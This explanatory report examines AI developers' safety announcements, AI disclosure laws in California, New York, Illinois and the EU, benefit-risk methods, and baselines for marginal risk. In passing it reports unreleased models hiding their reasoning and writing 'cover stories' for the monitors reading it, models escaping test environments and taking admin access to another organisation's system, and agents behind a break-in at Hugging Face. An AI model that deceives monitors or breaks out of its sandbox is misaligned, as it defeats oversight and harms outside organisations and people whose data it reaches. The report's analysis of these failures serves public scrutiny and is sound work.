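- It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring and controls.
- After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

The six weeks apply only to the pretraining delay. Lotz's (2026) *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, for Axios, correctly reported the pretraining delay and the paused launches as separate measures. So did a CNN report, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although its headline mentions only the releases.

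*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, WPXI's version of an Associated Press report, describes the training delay accurately but doesn't mention that Anthropic also paused some releases. The word "latest" in the headline could also mislead readers, because most people would take it to mean a model they can already use.

Other reporters merged the two measures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, wrote in Fortune that the company was slowing a release, but cited the delay to training as evidence. At CyberScoop, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei correctly on the paused releases but applied the six-week delay to them. This implied that a finished model would arrive six weeks late, which Amodei had not announced.

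The difference between the release pause and the pretraining delay matters for judging the danger. By pausing releases, Anthropic admitted that its protections against misuse were not yet good enough for models it would otherwise have launched. The pretraining delay concerns theft and alignment, not those protections, and applies to a model that Anthropic has yet to train and that will need further work after pretraining before anyone can buy it. A business that read an account merging the two might expect a new model in January, when pretraining would only be starting.

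Anthropic could have avoided some of the confusion. Amodei announced several measures with different purposes in an essay of more than 4,000 words, and most readers don't know the word "pretraining". The announcement would have been harder to misreport if he had written, "We have postponed work on a model we have not started to build, and separately we are holding back some finished ones."

In October, Anthropic had already disclosed what looks like the same delay. It told investors, in the risks section of the filing for its stock market listing, that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The filing gave protection against theft as the reason. By the time of the essay, Anthropic had added alignment as a second reason.

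### The case that the warnings are marketing

A developer that says its model is dangerously capable is also telling customers and investors that the model is capable. If nobody can check the claim, the developer risks little by making it. Tech Trenches makes this criticism of Anthropic in some detail, and parts of its argument are stronger than others.

Its best point is that outsiders cannot verify the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and the company decides when its security is good enough. A LessWrong commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* suggested instead that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, the delay would barely have slowed the company's work.

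The blog post also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the company's listing on 19 November. This is a fair reason to doubt that Anthropic had given up much for the sake of caution by then, though it does not show that the danger was invented.

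The argument from timing is weaker. Tech Trenches notes that every warning in 2026 came close to a launch or a financing event, but says this does not prove anyone planned it. Anthropic had so many of these events that most dates would have been close to one. The period from the September essay to the November one lasted 80 days, counting both. It included four of the dates in the post: the September launch, the October filing, the November launches and the listing. Of the 80 days, 69 were within 11 days of at least one of these dates, so a warning on a randomly chosen day would have had about an 86% chance of falling that close to one.

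The share price is also weak evidence that investors reward talk of danger. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the essay, according to Nolan, and were up 15.9% by the close, according to WPXI. But the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy it, and Tech Trenches concedes that nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

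A developer's warning can also be criticized as a way to win rules that hurt its rivals. Amodei wants a law requiring companies at or near the frontier to accept government testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its listing, can afford this more easily than a smaller company trying to catch up. That is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but a company may sincerely want a rule that also hurts its rivals, so the advantage doesn't settle whether the warning is true.

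### What the companies can say in reply

The usual reply is that the warnings cost money. In October, Amodei published a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was not to offer the Mythos-class models to general customers from February to June. Constantin quotes him as saying this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Another was to run biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

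In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to make them. A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if the company could have avoided it. Amodei did not say how much revenue was lost, and Anthropic still got some benefit from Mythos, since some of the world's largest companies were trying it out.

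The stock market filing is better evidence. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something. Anthropic also warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. It would be odd to give share buyers that warning if the pauses were only for show, but companies that go public routinely list risks.

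It is not clear that Anthropic tried to frighten investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But thezvi's close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* found that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If fear were mainly a way of raising money, the filing would probably emphasize the danger more.

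According to Nolan, Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Such moves are hard to fake for long because hundreds of colleagues would notice if the new jobs did not exist.

Outside partners and testers can confirm the danger as well as the company's motives. The Mythos partners could see the flaws for themselves, though Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. The AI Security Institute had nothing to sell. For the training delay, the closest thing to an independent test is the work of METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's risk report. METR worked inside the company from August to October and estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a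 range of 1.3 to 3 times. This supports Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development, but it does not confirm the delay. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anthropic can be both sincere and self-interested when it warns about AI, though people often argue over which it is. A warning that benefits the company may still be correct. Amodei is open about how safety helps his company. He writes in the November essay that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, hoping rivals will copy the practice. His plan requires safety to be good for business, so evidence that Anthropic gains from its warnings cannot show that it doesn't believe them.

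### What would tell a warning from an advertisement?

Evidence helps us choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose a reader thinks a warning is equally likely to reflect a real danger or to be an advertisement. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a worried company would publish an alarming essay 90% of the time and an opportunistic company would do so 80% of the time. After reading the essay, the reader should put the chance of a real danger at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80), or about 53%, only slightly higher than the 50% she started with.

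Suppose an independent laboratory tests the model and confirms the dangerous ability. If tests like this give that result 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not, the confirmation raises the chance that the danger is real from 50% to 80%. It is stronger evidence than any number of sincere-sounding essays, because an opportunistic company cannot easily produce it.

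The four cases differ a lot in how much evidence of this kind they offer:

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra | Training delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test of the danger | Only after the announcement | AI Security Institute, the same month | None in OpenAI's explanation | METR measured the pace of progress |
| Claim that could prove false | None about the amount of misuse | Particular flaws, some with hashes | None, because the "bar" has no definition | Dates, but outsiders cannot check them |
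| Cost to the developer | Small, as it had no product to sell | About four months without general sales | A planned launch | A later start, of unknown value |
| Condition for ending the restriction | A review after six months | Stronger cyber safeguards | Meeting the bar | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

Mythos is the strongest case because a finished model can be tested, not because Anthropic was more sincere in April than in November. When a company delays training, there is no model to test, so the evidence would have to be about the company's conduct.

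Such evidence would be easy to produce. Before the original start date, Anthropic could have given its training schedule and the security standard it wanted to reach to an outsider, who could later confirm that the start had moved and that the standard was met before training began. Anthropic already has people who could do this, since according to Johnson it has embedded METR, SecureBio and Accenture with what it calls employee-like access. The 14-day wait also lacks such evidence. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge which research is exempt as safety work, but that he does not say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log.

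Readers can also check whether a company gives the same account to people with different interests. Amodei wrote in a November essay that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Six weeks earlier, journalists had obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, which would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part. Anthropic may have genuinely changed its mind, but a reader who knew only the essay would have thought the company's record on the question was simpler than it was.

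### What the public does not hear about unreleased models

All four announcements reached the public because a company decided to make them, or at least to explain itself. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's September essay, in which he concedes that although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

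Less information is available about models that stay inside the company. Anthropic's August risk report covered one, but most news of such models has come from their successes and accidents. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios on 24 November, gives examples of each. With the help of an unreleased version of Claude, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. Unreleased models were also responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. The public rarely sees ordinary test results, which would show how often such models misbehave.

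More than two dozen people who knew about the debates inside the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. They said some models were hard or impossible to contain in tests, and some also hid their reasoning or wrote a harmless-looking "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If that is true, it weakens a safeguard OpenAI relied on for GPT-6 Astra, whose monitors read the model's written reasoning.

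Some sources thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent misuse by customers, but everyone outside the companies would lose the direct benefits.

Both companies responded, but neither gave figures. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company may hold back even when that puts it at a disadvantage, and that it had already delayed pretraining for security reasons. Anthropic directly addressed internal-only models, but neither company said whether the models hide their reasoning or how many employees think they should be kept internal.

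Readers cannot settle those questions from the report either. Unnamed employees can reveal things they would be fired for saying openly, but readers cannot judge how much each of them knows or what they want. Worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than content ones, and two dozen sources are a small fraction of two companies with thousands of employees. "Many employees" could mean thirty or a thousand. Axios also ran the story under the words "models too powerful to ever release", which overstates what the sources agreed on, since some thought the problems were fixable.

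Legally required disclosures sometimes reveal more than leaks or voluntary statements. In its October filing for prospective shareholders, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One of them used a stored password to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, then opened an individual's personal data. NDTV describes these details as previously undisclosed.

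## What do regulators require developers to publish, and do they weigh benefits?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws to protect people whom frontier models might harm. These laws require developers to explain the risk of catastrophe and their safeguards, but not to estimate how people would benefit from a model. Securities law separately requires disclosures to protect prospective investors, and Anthropic disclosed its models' escapes in a stock market filing required by that law.

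### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, meaning those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website, follow it and review it every year. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. The law doesn't set capability thresholds, so each developer writes the rules that the state will hold it to.

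The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions, and summarises the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with the same information is enough. The company may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

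"Catastrophic risk" here means only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. If criminals used a model for 10,000 separate frauds costing $200,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the $1 billion threshold.

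The definition also sets a baseline by excluding risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form without a general-purpose AI model. A dangerous recipe doesn't count, for example, if it is already in a library book. The state is therefore asking partly about marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. The exclusion covers only information, so a developer could not use it to excuse a model that carries out an attack.

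The public learns much less about models that stay inside the company. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders for something other than testing. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are confidential because, the legislature reasoned, publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

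Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From 2027 the public will get a yearly summary without names. But a loss of control counts as critical only if somebody is killed or injured, the harm is catastrophic, or a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify.

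### When a statement is misleading

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that ignored plain signs that its test environment was insecure could therefore break the law by saying it was secure, even if it sincerely believed so.

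The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. It applies only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, $1 million is 0.005% of annual revenue, although a public finding that the company had misled people might cost it much more.

The ban may also encourage developers to be vague. If a developer writes that attackers get through all its safeguards in fewer than one in a thousand attempts, an investigator can try to disprove it. A claim that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is much harder to disprove because the phrase has no agreed meaning.

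California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is about this kind of statement, but the state sued under laws older than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the other for public nuisance. An unfair-competition claim can be based on violations of other laws, so the state could still use SB 53.

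According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that the company ignored or missed signs for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit became public.

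The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53, but it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 incidents are losses of control during testing that OpenAI itself reported, and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks.

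The nuisance claim comes closer to weighing benefits than anything in SB 53. According to IBTimes UK, the state says that unsafe tests endanger companies, public bodies and anyone online, and that society gains too little from them to justify the danger. A judge may therefore have to consider the testing's benefits. But the judge would be ruling after the harm, and on how OpenAI tested its models rather than on whether people should have access to them.

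SB 53 mentions benefits in its opening findings. The legislature expected AI to help with medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, and thought regulation should balance benefits against material risks. The duties that follow do not reflect that balance. A developer has to list a model's intended uses but doesn't have to show that the model performs well at them.

### New York's deadlines and Illinois's auditors

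New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment replacing the version the legislature passed in 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies most of SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the transparency report and the ban on misleading statements.

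New York's deadlines and penalties are stricter. A developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules requiring developers to publish more, without the state passing another law. The New York law's findings list the same hoped-for benefits in medicine and wildfire forecasting as California's, but omit the sentence about balancing benefits and risks.

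Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, and the penalties match New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law also requires the same framework and transparency reports as California's (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). According to the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

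An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which readers of a system card cannot do. But the audit covers only whether the company followed its own framework. If the framework permits a release once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, the auditor can confirm that the right people made that judgement, but not that the remaining risk was worth taking.

### How the European Union decides that a risk is acceptable

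The EU's AI Act has stricter duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The detail is in a Code of Practice published in July 2025, and its Safety and Security chapter applies to these models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

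Under the chapter, a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable in several steps:

1. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. For each of these four it defines measurable tiers, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level.
3. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why that makes the result acceptable.
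4. It adds a safety margin, because tests may miss an ability and users may get around a safeguard.
5. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it.

The Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. The criteria it lists all concern risk, so benefits can count only when the developer decides how much risk to accept. A company that expects a model to speed up medical research might set a higher risk limit, and it would not have to disclose this in the public summary.

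The developer must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time of release, or up to 15 working days later if the developer provides an interim report. In the full report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable, how large the safety margins are and what would make the justification fail. It must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary leaves out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken the safeguards. It describes the results and safeguards only at a high level, so readers may learn that a model passed without learning why the developer thought the pass mark was high enough.

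The Code sets lighter duties, with no public summary required, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full process or been on the market before the Code appeared, and the developer must know it well enough to compare the two. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests of dangerous abilities, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. These lighter duties save work on minor updates, but a mistake about the reference model could carry over to its successors.

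In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's provision on misleading information covers what a developer supplies to the Commission on request. Unlike California's law, it does not generally ban misleading the public.

| Law | What the public gets | Timing | What only officials get | Maximum fine |
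|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework and transparency report | Report by release | Internal-use assessments and incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same documents | Report by release, from 2027 | The same material | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same documents, plus a redacted audit | Audits from 2028 | The unredacted audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
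| EU, AI Act and Code | Summaries, where necessary | Full report to officials around release | Full framework and Model Report | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### An American attempt to count both sides

In 2024, a US agency did try to assess benefits and risks by the same method. President Biden had ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA, to study powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The agency looked at marginal risks and marginal benefits, meaning those that open weights add to what closed models and other technologies already bring. Both had to meet three conditions:

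- The effect is larger with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is larger than with other technology, such as a search engine or a small AI model.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those already available to download.

Suppose a clinic wants to summarise patient records without sending them to another company. It can run an open model on its own computers but not a closed one, and a search engine doesn't write summaries. But if last year's open model does the job equally well, releasing a better one adds no marginal benefit for this clinic. Likewise, if a closed model writes equally persuasive scam letters for the same criminals, the letters are no reason to restrict open weights in particular.

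The method prevents the common trick of comparing all of a technology's benefits with only its additional risks. The software company Databricks did roughly this in its comment to the agency, writing that the benefits of open models "substantially outweigh the marginal risks". Most of the commenters the agency cites in support of its approach asked for an analysis of marginal risk, and few mentioned marginal benefit. Several of these commenters were companies with an interest in open models, including Meta and GitHub.

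NTIA did not think that a small marginal risk made a model safe, and it warned that it would be unwise to distribute an unsafe open model merely because equally unsafe systems exist. It also conceded that researchers mostly study models after their release, so their evidence provides a baseline but cannot show how much risk the next model will add. Proof that a restriction was justified might come only after people had downloaded the weights, when nobody could recall them.

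The agency recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. It wanted the government to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. That was reasonable given the weak evidence, but it depended on somebody continuing to collect more.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models as good for innovation and American influence. In December he signed an order against state regulation of AI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it absurd for the federal government to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing either, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). New York's final amendment and Illinois's law both came after the December order.

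The laws that followed require developers to address catastrophes, but not one of OpenAI's main arguments for release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the future is safer if power is widely distributed and more people can help build defences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If they are right, one benefit of release is that it reduces risk. In a public assessment of marginal benefits, they would at least have to say by how much.

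### How the FDA weighs a drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs benefits against risks whenever it considers a new medicine. Its benefit-risk framework has four parts: the condition, the existing treatments, the medicine's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each part, FDA staff set out the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. They finish with an overall judgement in words, because no formula converts a benefit to memory and a side effect such as headaches into the same unit.

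Lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease that the FDA fully approved in July 2023, shows why the reasons matter. The disease gets steadily worse and has no cure, and most existing drugs only ease the symptoms for a time. In the main trial, of 1,795 people, those on lecanemab declined by 1.21 points in 18 months on an 18-point dementia scale, compared with 1.66 for those on a placebo. The 0.45-point difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, but doctors disagree about whether patients would notice it.

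Brain scans showed swelling in 12.6% of people on the drug and 1.7% of those on the placebo. Most had no symptoms, though in rare cases the swelling can be fatal. It was much more common in people with two copies of a gene variant. The FDA judged that the benefit outweighed the risk. It required a prominent warning and recommended regular scans.

The European Medicines Agency reviewed the same trial and at first disagreed. Its experts recommended against approval in July 2024, then in November supported the drug for people with no more than one copy of the gene variant. The agencies reached different answers from the same figures because they valued a small delay in decline differently and considered different patients. Readers can follow the disagreement because the agencies explained their decisions.

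### Two rules for accepting a risk

British safety law, by contrast, requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court ruling on a miner's death, an employer may refuse a further precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, not merely greater than it.

As an invented example, suppose a chemical works has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 20 people, and will operate for 25 years. The expected number of deaths is 0.0001 × 20 × 25 = 0.05. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, removing the risk is worth £100,000. A safety system costing £300,000 might still be compulsory, while the company could probably refuse one costing £5 million. The law sets no fixed ratio of cost to benefit.

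The rule weighs the cost of more safety but not the benefit of the activity. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, considers benefits when it decides whether a risk is tolerable. It treats some risks as too high whatever the benefit, except in extraordinary circumstances, and others as too low to worry about. It expects people to tolerate risks between these levels for the sake of what they gain, provided the employer has reduced those risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

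Railways in parts of Europe have used a simpler rule, known by the French initials GAMAB, for "globally at least as good". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that a new system must not be more dangerous overall than the existing state of the art. A driverless train may introduce a new kind of accident if it prevents at least as much harm elsewhere. The rule does not allow extra overall danger in return for a faster journey.

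### Could any of this work for a frontier model?

The best reason to borrow the FDA's framework is that it would bring a developer's scattered claims together. OpenAI published attack scores, refusal rates and hopes for defenders when it released GPT-6 Astra, but it never explained how they added up to a decision. Filling in the FDA's headings for one use of the model, finding and repairing software flaws, quickly reveals what is missing:

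| Part | Lecanemab | GPT-6 Astra, for software repair |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Early Alzheimer's disease | Undiscovered flaws, of unknown number |
| Existing options | Mostly drugs that ease symptoms | Human experts, other tools, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Benefit | 0.45 points less decline in 18 months | Two new flaws found in one test, but no count of repairs |
| Risk and its management | Swelling in 12.6%; warnings and scans | 8.5% of forbidden requests not refused; classifiers and monitoring |
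| Who decides | The FDA | OpenAI |

OpenAI reported that monitoring added about 20% to the computing its monitored models needed. Under the British rule, it would also have to list the safeguards it rejected and show that their cost was grossly disproportionate. The rail rule would set a minimum standard that did not depend on what a company considered "acceptable", and one careless operator could not lower it for others. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

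One argument against using drug-style benefit-risk assessments for frontier models is that these models have many uses and can harm people who never use them. With lecanemab, a doctor can advise someone with two copies of the gene variant not to take the drug. An assessment of a model's use in software repair would not cover its use in homework or biology. A developer could assess each major use separately, but would be tempted to choose the uses that look best.

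Frontier models are also harder to test in trials than drugs are. Half the patients in the lecanemab study got a placebo, so researchers could see what the drug added. A model's release has no such comparison group, because its effects can't be confined to half the world. A smaller trial could, for example, give the model to some security teams and count the vulnerabilities they fix, but it would not measure what attackers do with the model. Even an 18-month trial would be too slow for many models, because their successors arrive within months.

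The British calculation requires a probability, but for catastrophes there is hardly any data to estimate it from. If one expert puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack killing 10,000 people at one in a million, and another puts it at one in a thousand, then at £2 million per death, preventing the attack is worth £20,000 a year by the first estimate and £20 million by the second. A company could therefore justify almost any safeguard, or almost none, depending on which estimate it chose.

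The rail rule is hard to apply to AI models. Engineers can compare accidents per passenger-kilometre on two lines that do the same job, but a new model often does jobs that no earlier system could, so it has no obvious equivalent. It may also cause less harm per user than the old one but attract ten times as many users. Williams and colleagues note that accidental harms, such as bad health advice, probably grow with the number of users.

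The most important difference is that a drug needs approval from an independent body, the FDA, before it can be sold. None of the four AI laws requires permission before release, although the European Commission can later order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models but does not license them. Giving a public body the power to approve models would not make it neutral. According to the Los Angeles Times, AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026 and helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. The state would therefore be weighing benefits that it shares.

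The FDA's written explanation is the easiest of its practices to adopt, because it needs neither a large trial nor a licence. A developer could set out the benefit it expects from one use, the evidence for it, the remaining risk and its reasons for accepting that risk. But SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's framework, not benefits. If California added a benefits section to the transparency report without extending the ban, a company that exaggerated benefits would be liable under ordinary consumer law, if at all.

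## Compared with what? How does the baseline change the stated risk?

A developer that explained its reasons as fully as the FDA does would still have to decide what to compare its model with. The lecanemab researchers chose their comparison, a placebo, before they had any results. A company releasing a frontier model can choose a baseline after seeing its test results, and the stated risk of the same model varies widely depending on the baseline.

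As with the swimming pool, the calculation is a subtraction:

marginal risk = R(with the model) − R(baseline)

R is the total risk over a stated period, so it depends on how many people try to do harm, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. In an invented example, 1,000 people a year attempt a harmful technical project, and 2% of them succeed without AI. A company then releases four models, and the success rate rises with each release, to 3%, 4.5%, 6.5% and 9%.

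When the fourth model comes out, the company can say that it raises the success rate by 2.5 percentage points over the third model, and a critic can say that success is now 4.5 times as likely as it was before AI. Both statements are true. Each year, 25 more people succeed than with the third model, and 70 more than without AI.

The company could also describe the rise from 6.5% to 9% as an increase of 38%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Someone who hears only "38%" can't tell whether the original risk was large or small.

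The example assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, which may be wrong. If the project became so much easier that 1,500 people tried it, 135 would succeed, which is 115 more than before AI instead of 70 more. Most tests of uplift measure only how well people do once they try, so they would miss the increase in attempts.

### Five baselines for one model

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the internet has improved a little over the years even without AI, that an expert working alone succeeds 40% of the time, and that a competitor already sells a model with which 8.5% of people succeed. The fourth model then has five different marginal effects:

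| Baseline | Success rate | Change with the fourth model |
|---|---|---|
| The world before AI | 2% | +7 points |
| Today's internet search, without AI | 2.5% | +6.5 points |
| A skilled human | 40% | −31 points |
| The company's previous model | 6.5% | +2.5 points |
| A competitor's model | 8.5% | +0.5 points |

The increase over the world before AI is 14 times the increase over the competitor's model, although nothing about the fourth model has changed.

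The comparison with a skilled human is the easiest to misread. It describes how good the model or its user is, so the negative result doesn't mean the model makes anybody safer. If only a few hundred experts could do the project and none of them wanted to, a model that made thousands of amateurs a quarter as good as an expert could add a lot of risk. A model may also beat experts on a written test but be little help to an amateur who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

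The first two baselines look almost the same but can become different over time. Companies often define the world before AI as the world in a particular year, whereas internet search gets better as people publish more. An internet without AI is also becoming hard to find, since search engines now put AI-written answers above their results.

### Before AI or after it

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort baselines into two groups. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models that people can already get. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. In the invented example, a company that reported "the marginal risk" without naming its baseline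 could mean either 7 points or half a point.

The right baseline depends on the question. A hospital's IT manager deciding whether a new release should change her plans needs a post-AI baseline, because she already has to defend against existing models. A pre-AI baseline is better for a voter who wants to know how much more dangerous AI has made the world.

Companies face a similar choice of baseline when they write their rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, describes the trade-off in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A baseline fixed at one date is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and it doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. A baseline that moves with the available technology avoids both problems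 but can allow "risk creep", the Forum's term for many small increases in risk that add up to a large one.

Some developers use both baselines. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. But under the rules OpenAI published in April 2025, it may adjust its safeguards after looking at a competitor's current model. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Elsewhere, however, the policy lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by the risks that other developers' models already pose. A developer could therefore say without contradiction that a model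 is far over a threshold and that it adds "little" risk, because the two statements have different baselines.

### Which companies compare themselves with competitors?

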